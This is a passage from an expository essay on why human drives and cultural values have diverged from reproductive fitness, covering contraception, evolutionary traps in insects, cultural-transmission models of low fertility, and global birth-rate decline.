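4. Of what each generation learns, 1 part in 10,000 becomes a lasting part of human culture.
5. 1.2 billion divided by 10,000 is about 120,000, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

Only the length of a generation is based on anything like a measurement. Pope calls two updates per second conservative and assumes that 1 part in 10,000 persists. The result scales with both numbers. Culture is about 1,200 times faster if 1 part in a million persists, and about 12 million times faster if 1 part in 100 does.

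Step 3 also assumes that one update in a brain accumulates about as much information as a whole generation of selection. Pope thinks the brain's update probably accumulates more. But a round of selection acts on thousands of genetic variants across an entire population, while much of what a brain learns in half a second is useful only briefly, such as where someone left their keys. Most of the lasting knowledge a person learns is also already known to others. A child learning to speak, for example, makes an enormous number of updates but usually adds nothing to the language.

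The estimate is more useful for explaining why culture made such a difference. In Pope's account, animals learn a great deal during their lives, but almost all of it is lost when they die, so a species can build up knowledge only through its genes. Once humans could pass on even a tiny fraction of what they learned, that fraction began to accumulate. The minnows and grouse show that other animals also pass on some of what they learn, but none has built up knowledge comparable to ours.

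### Which estimates bear on human drives

The estimates disagree less than they seem to, because each measures something different:

| Estimate | What it compares | How much faster culture is | Bearing on the environment that drives face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyson | 200,000 years of human evolution with 200 years of moving to cities | 1,000 times | Concerns living conditions, but compares two unlike changes |
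| Perreault, 2012, over one year | Sizes of artefacts with sizes of animals' bodies | 1.5 times | Very little, as much of the change may be error |
| Perreault, 2012, over 1,000 years | The same | 5.7 times | Some, but many of the animals have short generations |
| Perreault, 2012, per generation | The same, without fossils | 35 to 42 times | The most relevant timescale, but for objects such as pots and arrowheads |
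| Lambert and colleagues | Songs, cars, novels and medical articles with fast-evolving animals | About the same speed | Little, for the same reason as the 1,000-year figure |
| Perreault, 2026 | Time taken to occupy the human range | 300 times | Indirect, as it measures how well people coped with new places |
| Pope | Lasting knowledge with rounds of selection | 100,000 times | Indirect, as knowledge can grow without changing what a drive leads to |

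The argument about drives needs a measure of how much the favoured strength of an appetite or desire changes in one human generation, and none of these figures provides one. The per-generation ratio comes closest because it uses the right unit of time. But the thickness of a pot has little to do with hunger or sexual desire, and a single invention such as the contraceptive pill can matter more than centuries of change in pottery.

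The argument does not depend on a very large speed ratio either. In the earlier worked example, selection closes about 4% of the gap in three generations if the change is sudden, and about 3% if the change is spread evenly over those generations. Both amounts are small, so it makes no practical difference whether culture is a hundred or a hundred thousand times faster. The pace starts to matter when a change takes many generations. If it is spread over a hundred generations, about 2,900 years, selection closes roughly half the gap in that time.

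Fast cultural change can also leave the trait value that selection favours unchanged. Fur clothing can keep a family's skin about as warm through an Arctic winter as it would be in a much warmer place, so there is weaker selection on how their bodies handle cold. The faster people can invent such protection, the less they need to adapt genetically.

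## How fixed drives come apart from reproduction

Some inventions, unlike fur clothing, give people what a drive makes them seek without the benefit that used to come with it. These inventions can lead people to behave in ways that no longer increase their fitness, and how they do so depends on how selection built the drives.

### From fitness to drives

Foragers who ate ripe fruit may have had slightly more surviving children than those who ignored it, but this difference took a lifetime to appear, so it couldn't guide their choice of what to eat. They could, however, taste sweetness immediately. Selection therefore produced a drive that responds to a cue, a signal that an animal can detect at once and that has usually accompanied something good for its fitness.

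The drive works through learning. Yudkowsky describes a taste bud as a sensor connected to reinforcement circuitry, which makes the eater want more food like what they just ate. A child who tastes honey enjoys it and looks for it again, whether or not the honey improved the child's chances of having descendants.

If our tastes tracked what helps us reproduce, they would change with our diets. *Adaptation executors* suggests that people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would then begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. Real appetites adjust a little. Sugar is less appealing after a large meal, for example, but that is a response to signs of fullness, which are also cues.

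Natural selection was unlikely to produce a desire for genetic fitness itself. Pope argues that ancestral humans had no concept of fitness, so selection could not favour brains that found it rewarding. Even with the concept, someone who tried to work out how each meal would affect their number of grandchildren would have spent a lot of effort and often been wrong. A liking for sweetness produced nearly the same behaviour with much less effort, as long as most sweet things were fruit or honey.

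### How contraception breaks the link

Several drives contribute to human reproduction. The writer Kaj Sotala lists the desires to have sex, to have children and to look after them. In the past, sex led to pregnancy, and the baby then aroused its parents' affection, which helped to keep it alive. A desire for children also helped, but a couple could raise a large family without a strong one.

Contraception interrupts the sequence after the first step. The couple still enjoy sex, but no baby arrives to arouse their affection. The size of their family now depends mostly on how many children they want.

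Suppose that, without contraception, women with strong sexual desire have six children on average and women with weak desire have five. If the difference in desire is partly genetic, the genes for strong desire spread. Now suppose that all these women use reliable contraception and stop at the two children they want. Both groups have the same number of children, so the genes for strong desire stop spreading, although the desire feels the same. If some women want three children and others want one, selection will begin to favour any genes that contribute to wanting three.

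*The evolution of personality disorders* suggests that contraceptives have made the uncommitted sexual strategy of psychopaths less successful in evolutionary terms, because men who have more partners no longer reliably have more children.

Sexual desire alone doesn't explain why people use contraception. They also need a reason to avoid pregnancy, such as a career, a lack of money or exhaustion from the children they already have. Contraception therefore involves both an old drive and reasons people acquire during their lives.

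### New options and new upbringings

A new environment can change people's behaviour by offering them new options, even if their drives and upbringing are the same as before. *Why do Big Macs taste so good?* discusses the Ache of South America, who still lived partly by hunting and gathering when anthropologists began to study them. An anthropologist who had lived with the Ache was asked whether they would enjoy a Big Mac, and said they would love one. If this expert's guess is right, an adult who grew up on game and wild plants would not need a modern childhood to like a hamburger.

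Pope explains the taste for ice cream in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Selection long ago gave humans brains that reward eating sugar, fat and salt. Ice cream is a recent invention, but eating it triggers this reward, so people who try it learn to like it and become more likely to seek it out again. Companies can then make money by selling whatever triggers the reward most strongly.

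A new environment can also change what people learn to value as they grow up. Suppose people have an inborn desire for the approval of others. A girl in a village where everyone admires large families may come to want eight children. If she had grown up in a city where people admire professional success, the same desire might have led her to want a career and one child.

In Pope's terms, the two upbringings are different training runs. We should expect two people raised so differently to want different things, even if neither would change much after moving to the other's surroundings.

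A critic commenting on Pope's essay about Yudkowsky replies that humans use some strategy to learn their values from their surroundings, including their parents. Selection presumably shaped that strategy too, so upbringing is not independent of evolution. For example, a child's tendency to copy successful adults could have raised fitness in a small band of foragers but could lower it in another environment.

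New options and changes in upbringing can both alter behaviour much faster than natural selection does, but new options can act sooner. A new food can change an adult's diet within a week, while values acquired in childhood may take a generation to change because many adults keep the ones they grew up with.

### Whether speed is the cause

To see what fast change and cue-based drives each contribute, we can vary them separately:

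| | Slow environmental change | Fast environmental change |
|---|---|---|
| **Cue-based drives** | Selection can readjust the drives, so behaviour stays fairly close to what fitness favours | The drives stay much the same, so behaviour departs from fitness if the old cues now mislead |
| **An explicit wish for fitness** | People can work out what to do, and selection also has time to act | People can still work out what to do, within the limits of what they know |

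When change is slow, a cue-based appetite that has become harmful can weaken over many generations. The fall in the genetic score for body fat during thousands of years of farming may be an example. Even then, a population may fail to adapt because it lacks the right genetic variation, as Brady and colleagues note.

Someone who explicitly wanted reproductive fitness could give up sweets without waiting for natural selection to reduce the craving for them. They might still use contraceptives to space out births if this helped more of their children survive. A man with this wish might also donate sperm as often as clinics allowed.

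A person who wanted as many descendants as possible could still make mistakes. Before anyone understood infection, a mother with this wish might have given her children dirty water, while a neighbour who merely disliked its smell avoided it. In a stable environment, a good cue can work better than a poorly informed plan. An explicit wish has the advantage when conditions change and people understand the change well enough to respond.

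Some people want a great many descendants, but no known species has this as its main inborn aim, so the bottom half of the table is based on reasoning rather than observation. It still suggests that fast change alone does not cause the divergence. The divergence also requires drives that rely on cues and a new environment in which those cues mislead, and contraception meets all three conditions.

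### Evolutionary traps in other animals

Other animals provide a test of the top half of the table, because humans have changed these animals' surroundings quickly and most of the animals have little or no culture. An evolutionary trap occurs when a cue that used to guide an animal well leads it to prefer a harmful option. Biologists often call it an ecological trap if the animal is choosing where to live or breed. *Evolution of the polycrisis* (Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers use "trap" almost exclusively for other species and usually prefer "mismatch" for humans.

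Many aquatic insects find water by its reflected light, which is largely polarized, meaning that its waves vibrate mostly in one direction. *Color polarization vision mediates the strength of an evolutionary trap* explains that this polarization was historically a reliable guide to places to feed, mate and lay eggs. Asphalt, glass and car paint also polarize light. According to Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies*, natural water bodies polarize 30 to 70% of the light they reflect, while artificial objects commonly polarize 80 to 99%. An insect that prefers the most strongly polarized light can therefore be more attracted to a road than to a river.

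*Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* reports that in the summers of 2012 and 2013, huge numbers of mayflies laid their eggs on the asphalt of a bridge over the Danube instead of in the river below. Earlier observers had recorded 1.5 million mayflies on a lit road surface in a single night. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* notes that eggs insects lay on such surfaces die.

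Traps can also be less deadly. *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps* describes red-backed shrikes in north-west Europe, which prefer open areas created by farming but breed less successfully there than in nearby forests.

The mayflies' habits had not changed, and they did not build the bridge. In humans, culture causes the fast change in surroundings, but the mayflies' case shows that such a change can stop a drive from leading to reproduction even in a species without culture.

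If slow selection is part of the problem, traps should weaken when animals have had enough generations to adapt. City moths offer some evidence of this. Florian Altermatt and Dieter Ebert collected spindle ermine caterpillars from five brightly lit urban populations and six dark rural ones, and raised them under the same conditions. They then released the adults in a large cage with a light trap at the far end. The urban moths' tendency to fly to the light was 30% weaker than the rural moths'. The species breeds once a year, so it has had about 100 generations in a century of street lighting, while humans have had three or four.

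The light may attract these moths as much as it ever did. Van de Schoot, Merckx and colleagues later measured 680 moths from the experiment (*Evolutionary change in flight-to-light response in urban moths*, 2024). The urban moths had slightly smaller wings, and moths with smaller wings were less likely to reach the trap. Selection may therefore have produced moths that fly less, perhaps partly because suitable habitat in cities is scattered, which can make long flights risky even without lamps. The researchers collected the caterpillars in the wild, so effects passed on by their mothers, or very early experience, could also explain some of the difference.

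Evidence from other species is thin. *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks under artificial light at night* reports abundant ecological effects of night lighting but little evidence so far that animals have evolved in response. Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues tested for such a response in dragonflies and damselflies at four localities in Mexico, where satellite images showed between 0 and 257 cars. They set out trays that polarized light strongly or weakly, some with water and some without. Insects from the more exposed localities behaved much like the others. Selection may have been weak, but with only four localities the study could also easily have missed a modest effect.

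At every locality, the trays attracted only some of the species present. The researchers suggest that the others may rely on different signs of water or already have ways of avoiding such traps. This fits the view that whether a species is trapped depends on how it uses its cues, as well as on fast change and artificial polarized light.

*Trapped by habitat choice* compares three ways animals might choose where to live. If each animal stays where it does well, no trap should form unless it misjudges how well it is doing. If animals inherit a fixed preference, a trap can last a long time. If they learn to prefer the habitat they grew up in, a trap is less stable, because a few will end up in the better habitat by chance, breed more successfully there, and raise offspring that prefer it. Animals that stay where they do well come closest to the bottom row of the table, since their choices depend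 more directly on results.

Learning can also free an animal from a trap within its lifetime, but only if it gets another chance. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* points out that some traps allow only one response in a lifetime. Humans get many chances to learn from the effects of food or contraception. But people usually learn from consequences they care about, such as illness or regret, and they may not care about having fewer descendants than other people.

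Humans also differ from the mayflies in how their traps arise. Roads resemble water by accident, but food companies deliberately look for whatever people find most rewarding. A new product is therefore more likely to appeal strongly to an old drive, whether or not it helps anyone reproduce.

### Sotala's objection

Sotala argues that this way of talking about evolution is misleading because selection never targeted fitness. On Sotala's view, selection favours particular traits at any given time, and fitness measures how strongly it favours them. When factory soot blackened English cities, for example, selection favoured dark peppered moths because birds found them harder to see. When the air became cleaner, selection favoured pale moths again.

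Sotala also imagines a breeder who lets mostly pale moths reproduce. Pale moths then have the highest fitness, but it would be odd to describe the breeder as aiming for fitness rather than for pale moths. Sotala says humans were likewise selected to want sex, children and many other things, and we still want them. People who put other desires ahead of having children have not abandoned the desires selection gave them.

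Defenders of the comparison reply that the two moth cases have different explanations. The breeder's taste determines which moths have high fitness. In the wild, a colour spreads because it helps moths survive and reproduce, which explains why selection favoured dark wings at one time and pale ones at another. Fitness is therefore more than a label for whichever colour spread.

More importantly, the argument requires only drives that used to lead to more descendants and now do so less often. Fitness does not have to be a target. Sotala accepts this weaker version but rejects the stronger claim that modern people pursue something completely different from what selection shaped them to want, and that we should expect equally drastic changes in AI.

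The disagreement is about how much behaviour has changed. Defenders point out that old drives can produce very new actions. People have always feared disease, but that fear only recently helped produce an international campaign that eradicated smallpox. Sotala answers that our ancestors would have understood the motive. Both can be right, because an old motive can affect reproduction in new ways.

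Sotala's evidence about family size challenges the contraception example more directly. People limited their families long before modern contraceptives, sometimes by killing newborns. Among the Ayoreo foragers of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births recorded during one period of fieldwork ended in infanticide. Foragers also tend to have fewer children than farmers, for whom children can be useful workers. Sotala concludes that humans evolved to weigh children against other goals according to circumstances, and that people in rich countries may be doing the same today. In a 2022 survey Sotala cites, 78% of respondents had children or wanted them.

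This shows that people wanted small families before modern times and that contraception mainly made the wish easier to act on, but not that small families still serve fitness. The 78% includes people who want only one child. A tendency to adjust family size to circumstances can also rely on cues that have become misleading. For a forager who had to carry her children between camps, another baby could endanger the ones she already had. A couple in a rich country may feel just as unable to cope with a third child, even though all three would almost certainly survive.

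## How cultural values can spread while lowering reproduction

A couple in a rich country who want only two children may be responding to misleading cues about how many they can cope with. They may also have picked up the preference from other people. The main rival to a pure mismatch account holds that culture undergoes its own selection, in which a value becomes common if enough people copy it, even if those who hold it leave fewer descendants.

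The geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and the biologist Marcus Feldman built the early mathematical models in the 1970s. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed the approach in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) and *Not by Genes Alone* (2005). Colleran (2016) notes in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* that the founding texts used falling fertility as a standard example of culture producing behaviour that does not maximise genetic fitness.

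### When a costly value spreads

Whether a value can spread while lowering reproduction depends largely on whom people learn it from. Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza (1976), in *Cultural and Biological Evolutionary Processes, Selection for a Trait under Complex Transmission*, modelled a skill that children could learn only from a parent who had it. If 10% of the children of skilled parents fail to learn it, the skill lasts only if it raises survival by more than about 11%. In the model, a skill that lowers survival always dies out. Values that pass only from parent to child are therefore subject to much the same selection as genes.

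But people also learn from friends, teachers and neighbours. Suppose a few people hold a rare value, such as a preference for small families, in a population of constant size. They have a fraction c fewer children than everyone else, and all their children adopt the value. Each of those children then converts h other people. For every carrier in one generation there are (1 − c)(1 + h) in the next, so the value spreads when

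(1 − c)(1 + h) > 1

If carriers of a value have 20% fewer children but each converts 0.3 others on average, the number of carriers grows by 4% per generation (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). At that rate, the number takes about 18 generations to double. If each carrier converted two people, it would more than double in one generation. A rapid change in family size therefore requires far more conversion than the minimum needed for the value to spread.

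The condition assumes that carriers are rare, so that almost everyone they meet is a possible convert, and that nobody gives the value up. If one in ten of the carriers' children abandoned it before converting anyone, the result would be 0.8 × 0.9 × 1.3 = 0.94, and the value would decline. A strong tendency to copy the majority would also hold back a rare value by reducing h.

Monks and nuns have recruited successors for centuries without having children. The formula doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that the carriers' children do the converting. If each carrier instead converts h of other people's children directly, each leaves 1 − c + h carriers in the next generation, and the value spreads when h is greater than c. A monk with no children (c = 1) must recruit more than one successor on average for the value to spread.

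In *Evolutionary dynamics of culturally transmitted, fertility-reducing traits*, Wodarz, Stipp and colleagues (2020) reach an equivalent condition in their simplest model, where h is the net number of people a carrier converts in a lifetime. They find that low death rates help a low-fertility value spread. Suppose carriers have 20% fewer children and gain one net convert for every 150 years they live. The value dies out if the average life is 25 years, which makes h about 0.17, but spreads if it is 80 years, which makes h about 0.53.

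In simulations by Wodarz and colleagues, fertility falls substantially within one to three generations, after death rates fall. This matches the usual historical order, but the result depends on assuming that people are more likely to copy those with fewer children than those with more. To justify this, they suggest that people with fewer children can put more into wealth and status, which makes others more likely to imitate them.

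### Why people copy values that lower fertility

Richerson and Boyd give a similar explanation, which the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Modern economies offer managers and professionals high pay and status, and people who postpone children to study and work are more likely to get these jobs. Those who get them then have more influence over what others believe. Colleran points out that only one person can become a company's chief executive, while most people can become parents. A teacher with no children can also influence hundreds of other people's children.

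People often copy the successful without knowing which of their habits led to the success. In one experiment that Richerson and Boyd describe, people who heard an opinion about student activism from an expert on the Ming dynasty were as likely to adopt it as people who heard one from an expert on student activism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) describes fieldwork in Fiji, where people thought to be good at growing yams were more likely to be asked for advice about fishing.

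A preference for small families can also spread along with something else people value. In a model by Yasuo Ihara and Marcus Feldman, which Colleran reviews, parents pass on a preference for education. Their children learn more from teachers and other adults outside the family, so a small-family norm among those adults spreads faster than it could from parent to child.

The Amish and Hutterites, North American religious communities, have kept large families despite considerable wealth. Richerson and Boyd argue that these communities' customs block the cultural influences that lowered fertility elsewhere. The case fits the theory, but these communities also differ from their neighbours in religion and work, so it is unclear how much of their high fertility comes from blocking outside influence.

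The theory is weaker at explaining how low fertility began. Colleran notes that modellers typically assume high-status people already have fewer children, without explaining why. Imitation is also hard to distinguish from calculation. A couple who see that successful neighbours have two children may copy them without thinking, or conclude that a small family would help their own children succeed.

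Cultural selection can involve a mismatch, since the old tendency to copy successful people lowers fitness if successful people now have fewer children. But a value that lowers reproduction can also spread without new technology or a misleading appetite, if people learn enough from those outside their family. In that case, slow natural selection helps explain why people remain susceptible to such values, but not why the values arise.

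### Why selection favoured learning from others

If copying can lower fitness, we need to explain why natural selection favoured it. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, examined this problem using an imaginary species in a changing environment. At any time, one of two behaviours is right and adds one unit of fitness, while the other subtracts one.

Individual learners always discover the right behaviour, but at a cost, as when a rat tries an unfamiliar food and sometimes poisons itself. Social learners avoid the cost by copying a random member of the previous generation. In each generation there is a chance u that the environment resets, after which either behaviour is equally likely to be right. If social learners make up a share p of the population, the average benefit of copying is

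(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u))

When copiers are rare, they nearly always copy someone who has recently checked the environment. As copiers become more common, they copy each other more often, and their information gets older. If everyone copies, nobody checks the environment, and the average benefit falls to zero.

Suppose u is 0.2 and individual learning uses up half the benefit, leaving 0.5. A rare copier gains 0.8, so copying spreads. It stops spreading when copiers make up 75% of the population, because copying then also yields only 0.5. Average fitness is the same as before anyone copied, and only 81% of the population behaves in the right way, down from 100%. Selection can therefore favour social learning even though it leaves the population no better off on average, a result known as Rogers's paradox.

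Human culture has plainly made people better off in many environments, including the Arctic, so Rogers looked for what the model leaves out. People in the model do not improve on what they copy, choose whom to copy or decide when copying is worthwhile. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* reports that adding people of different ages does not remove the paradox, and that culture must make individual learning easier or more accurate to raise average fitness.

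One solution is to copy first and learn individually only if the result is unsatisfactory. If everyone in the example did this, and could recognise a wrong behaviour with no loss of benefit, copying would give the right answer 90% of the time. Only the other 10% would have to learn individually, so the average benefit would rise from 0.5 to 0.95.

This works only if people notice their mistakes. Someone who copies a bad fishing method soon catches fewer fish, but a couple who copy a small-family norm may be satisfied with the result. They then have no reason to question the norm, even if it lowers their fitness.

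Checking whether a practice works can also be misleading. Manioc, a starchy root, can release cyanide unless people process it carefully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the bitter taste disappears before the root is safe to eat, and that symptoms of poisoning appear only much later. A cook who trusted her own judgement might therefore stop too soon, but copying every step would keep her safe. Selection could therefore favour copying practices without understanding them, which also leaves people open to copying values that lower their fitness.

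### How tightly genes constrain culture

An older view held that culture could not depart far from what favours fitness. The biologist E. O. Wilson wrote that "the genes hold culture on a leash", which *The Role of Canalization and Plasticity in the Evolution of Musical Creativity* takes to mean that bodies and inborn tendencies limit what culture can become. Some sociobiologists went further, arguing that if learned behaviour tended to lower fitness, selection would have altered or destroyed the capacity for culture, so we should expect such behaviour to raise it.

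Rogers tested this argument by calculating how closely behaviour in the model matches what selection would favour. Where social learning evolves, the correlation between them is

correlation = efficiency of individual learning / efficiency of social learning

Efficiency here means the share of the possible benefit that remains after subtracting the losses involved in learning and, for copying, the risk that the information is out of date. In the example, the correlation is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. The correlation is never zero, so genes always constrain culture, but the constraint can be very weak.

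On this account, how far culture can depart from what natural selection favours depends on the behaviour. Rogers suggests that Ache foragers choose food well because its availability changes quickly, which makes tradition a poor guide. Hunting techniques are harder to work out alone and go out of date more slowly, so they may match the environment less closely. The model applies poorly to social behaviour, where success depends on what others do. Competition for status through education is probably an example.

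Natural selection can also take many generations to counteract a value that lowers reproduction. Suppose everyone holds a value that reduces their number of children by 20%, and a gene makes its carriers immune to it. Carriers would have 25% more children than other people, a very large advantage compared with those found in the ancient DNA studies. In the simplest model, where each child inherits the gene from a single parent, the gene would still take about 21 generations, or 600 years, to spread from 1% to 50% of the population.

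### How culture weakens natural selection

Fur clothing weakens selection on how bodies handle cold, and other inventions can do the same for other traits. Suppose short-sighted people once had 5% fewer surviving children because they had more accidents and found less food. Glasses could remove this difference. Genes for short sight would then stop declining, although their carriers would be just as short-sighted without glasses.

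Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood of the University of Maine argue that this happens routinely in modern societies. The university's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* gives their examples of caesarean sections and fertility treatment, which let people have children when they otherwise could not.

Culture can strengthen selection too, as dairying did for the ability to digest milk. Fogarty and Otto (2024), in *Signatures of selection with cultural interference*, describe how slash-and-burn farming created standing water and increased people's contact with malaria-carrying mosquitoes. As a result, a gene variant that protects people with one copy from malaria, but causes sickle-cell disease in those with two, became more common. Fogarty and Kandler (2020), in *The fundamentals of cultural adaptation*, suggest that even a slightly useful cultural practice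 could also keep a declining population alive long enough for helpful genes to spread.

Fogarty and Otto also model a different way that culture can interfere with selection. A useful new gene may first appear in someone who lacks a useful cultural practice. If children with the gene tend to learn from the parent who shares it, they will also tend to lack the practice. They therefore do less well than the gene alone would allow, and the gene becomes more likely to disappear. The gene has become associated by chance with lacking the practice, but the practice, unlike glasses, has not made the gene less useful.

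This effect is strong only if children almost always copy the parent they resemble genetically, which Fogarty and Otto consider unlikely. They find a wider range of effects when genes influence which practices people prefer. A useful gene spreads more slowly if its carriers tend to reject a useful practice, and faster if they tend to adopt it. The model therefore does not show that culture generally weakens selection. It also covers only learning from parents, not from the peers and teachers who matter most to the spread of low-fertility values.

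In a 2025 paper in *BioScience*, Waring and Wood make the much broader claim that culture is overtaking genes as the main force in human evolution. An earlier version from 2020, *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, sets out the reasoning. Culture adapts faster than genes and lets people pass on very flexible behaviour, so humans rely on it more and more. Many of its most useful products, such as hospitals and legal systems, belong to groups rather than individuals. Waring and Wood conclude that humans may be changing from individuals that evolve genetically into groups that evolve culturally, much as single cells once became multicellular organisms.

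The University of Maine acknowledges that biologists have been sceptical that humans are undergoing such a transition. One difficulty is showing that selection acts on groups. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a herd of fast deer leaves more offspring than a herd of slow ones, but perhaps only because each fast deer is more likely to escape predators. Similarly, a society with good hospitals can grow faster without selection acting on the society as a whole.

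Waring also argues for the theory by asking whether a person's genes or country matters more to how their life turns out. This question is about well-being, so the answer does not show that genetic evolution has slowed. Selection can continue through inherited differences in how many children people want, even where almost every child survives.

### Hanson's argument about cultural drift

In *Beware Cultural Drift*, Hanson argues that selection against cultures with harmful norms has weakened. There used to be many small, fairly separate cultures, and those with such norms could lose people or territory to their neighbours. Today there are fewer distinct cultures, and wealth and peace let them survive mistakes that would once have destroyed them. Their norms also change quickly. Hanson expects these cultures to drift towards values that make them less able to sustain themselves, and regards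 low fertility as an example.

Contact between cultures can spread a harmful value and also remove the alternatives that might have outcompeted it. If one of a thousand isolated villages adopted a norm that halved its births, families from other villages could take over its land within a few generations, and the norm would disappear. But if contact led all thousand to copy the norm, no neighbours would be left to replace them.

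The argument assumes that selection among cultures used to be strong enough to keep their norms useful, which is difficult to establish. It also assumes that this selection would favour high fertility. In a theory that Colleran reviews, however, societies compete for development, resources and immigrants. A rich society with few births could succeed by attracting people from elsewhere, and poorer societies might then copy its values.

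Selection can also continue among groups within a society. Colleran describes a model by Martin Kolk and colleagues in which high fertility eventually returns if children reliably adopt their parents' preferences about family size. Low fertility can last if children often depart from those preferences and new ways of life that favour small families keep appearing. A community like the Amish could therefore make up a growing share of the population, but only if enough of its children stay in it.

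## Falling birth rates as a test of the argument

Colleran describes how, over the past 200 years, people of very different religions, languages and economies have begun to limit their families to about two children. The Amish, who still have large families, are an exception. Because the others had fewer children while becoming richer, when they could have fed more, falling birth rates are the strongest human evidence that behaviour no longer maximises fitness. The cause is harder to establish, because several explanations predict small families and they differ on what part the slowness of natural selection plays.

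### The size of the fall

Demographers usually measure births with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if, at each age, she gave birth as often as women of that age do now. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to keep its size without immigration. Two children replace their parents, and the bank MUFG's *Startling Math of TFR* (2026) explains that the extra 0.1 makes up for children who die young or never become parents.

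Birth rates in most of Europe began to fall in the second half of the nineteenth century. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* describes a first stage, lasting until about 1970, in which fertility fell from more than five children per mother to fewer than three. Women then began to have their first child later, at around 30 in countries such as Germany and Spain, and fertility often dropped below replacement. The European Union's fertility rate was 1.34 in 2024, the lowest since the series began in 2001, according to The Brussels Times' *EU fertility falls to historic low, exposing decades-long population challenge* (2026).

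The American birth rate has also reached a record low of 53 births per 1,000 women (KFBK News Radio, *U.S. Fertility Rate Hits Record Low*, 2026). Mann (2026), in *U.S. birth rate drops to record low*, reports that the drop would have been greater if women over 30 had not been having more children. This shift to later births makes yearly figures harder to interpret, because the total fertility rate falls while women are postponing births, even if they eventually have as many children as their mothers did.

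The worldwide fall in fertility took about sixty years. StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World* puts the global rate at 5.3 births per woman in 1963 and about 2.2 in 2026. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives 3.31 for 1990 and 2.25 for 2024. Of the world's 20 largest economies, 19 are now below 2.1 on the UN estimates that MUFG collected, and the exception is Saudi Arabia, at 2.27. India is at 1.93, Indonesia is at 2.08, and the lowest of the 20 is at 0.76.

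Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick conclude that humanity as a whole probably fell below replacement fertility in 2026 for the first time in history, according to *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* (2026). A global rate of 2.2 births per woman can be too low, because parents in countries where more children die young need more than 2.1 births to replace themselves. The two researchers expect the world's population to peak in 2056, according to Aris's *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026). The UN's 2024 projection puts the peak in the mid-2080s at about 10.3 billion, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century* (2024).

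### Three explanations

If selection shaped people to turn resources into descendants, prosperity should lead to larger families. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, report that richer men did have more children in a range of pre-industrial societies. In modern societies the link has weakened or reversed. Daniel Vining, in the title of a 1986 paper, called this conflict between social and reproductive success "the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology". In 1998 the anthropologist Monique Borgerhoff Mulder was still asking, in the title of a review, whether researchers were "any closer to an evolutionary explanation".

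On the mismatch account, selection gave people drives for sex and status, both of which used to lead to children. Contraception now separates sex from births, and the pursuit of status takes up years in which people could have started families. Colleran notes that many evolutionary psychologists favour this account but almost nobody has modelled it. A version that relies on modern contraceptives alone doesn't fit the dates well, since European fertility was falling long before the pill. Couples in many of these declines relied heavily on withdrawal. The account therefore needs another factor that was new in the nineteenth century, such as wider competition for status.

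A value can spread even if it lowers its carriers' birth rate, provided they convert enough people outside their families. The cultural account starts from this fact and predicts that small families will spread through social contact, and that groups with little outside contact will resist the change.

The third account is that parents have fewer children to give each a better start. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* lists reasons why this trade-off matters more in modern economies. Children no longer help to produce the family's food or income, and fewer relatives are available to look after them. Fewer children die from causes their parents cannot control, so what parents spend on a child is less likely to be wasted. Skilled work also requires years of schooling.

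This third account has two versions. In the first, the better start eventually leads to more descendants, so small families increase fitness. In the second, which the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan developed, people evolved to strive for wealth and status because these used to lead to surviving children. People still balance family size against wealth and status, although these no longer lead to more descendants.

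| Explanation | Later descendants of small families | Other predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch in drives for sex and status | No gain | Fertility falls where new conditions separate sex or status from births |
| Cultural transmission | No gain | Low fertility follows contact with people outside the family |
| Investment that serves fitness | More in the long run | Children of small families do better, and their lines eventually grow |
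| Investment in status alone | No gain | Children of small families do better, but their lines do not grow |

Kaplan's version is itself a mismatch explanation, in which status has become the misleading cue. The accounts are also compatible. For example, parents might start having fewer children because schooling has become expensive, and their neighbours might then copy them.

### Relatives, neighbours and schools

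Newson and colleagues, whose work Colleran reviews, propose that people encourage relatives to have children slightly more than they encourage others. A niece's baby, unlike a colleague's, carries some of the aunt's genes. In a village where people talk mostly with relatives, this bias and natural selection can together maintain a norm of large families. When people move away to study or work, relatives make up less of their social circle, and the norm gradually weakens.

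The model shows that this could happen, but the evidence on real families is mixed. According to Colleran, relatives' effects on fertility vary widely, and relatives often disagree about how many children a woman should have.

The order in which groups changed is better evidence for cultural transmission. Fertility tends to fall first among more educated groups and then among their neighbours, at lower and lower levels of economic development, especially where the neighbours share a language, ethnicity or religion. If the cost of raising children were the whole explanation, we would expect fertility in poorer groups to fall only once their own economies had developed as far. But contact between neighbouring groups can also bring clinics, schools and jobs, which directly change the cost of raising children.

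Education is one of the most consistent predictors of small families, but it does not distinguish between the explanations either. A girl who stays at school gains skills that raise her earnings, which fits the investment account, but she also spends her days with teachers and classmates instead of relatives, which fits the cultural one.

### Do small families gain descendants later?

Only one of the explanations in the table predicts that small families will eventually have more descendants, so researchers can test it with records covering several generations. Goodman and colleagues studied 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. Their parents had 3.2 children on average, and they had 1.7 themselves. The researchers used national registers to follow their descendants to the end of 2009, by which time almost all of their grandchildren had been born.

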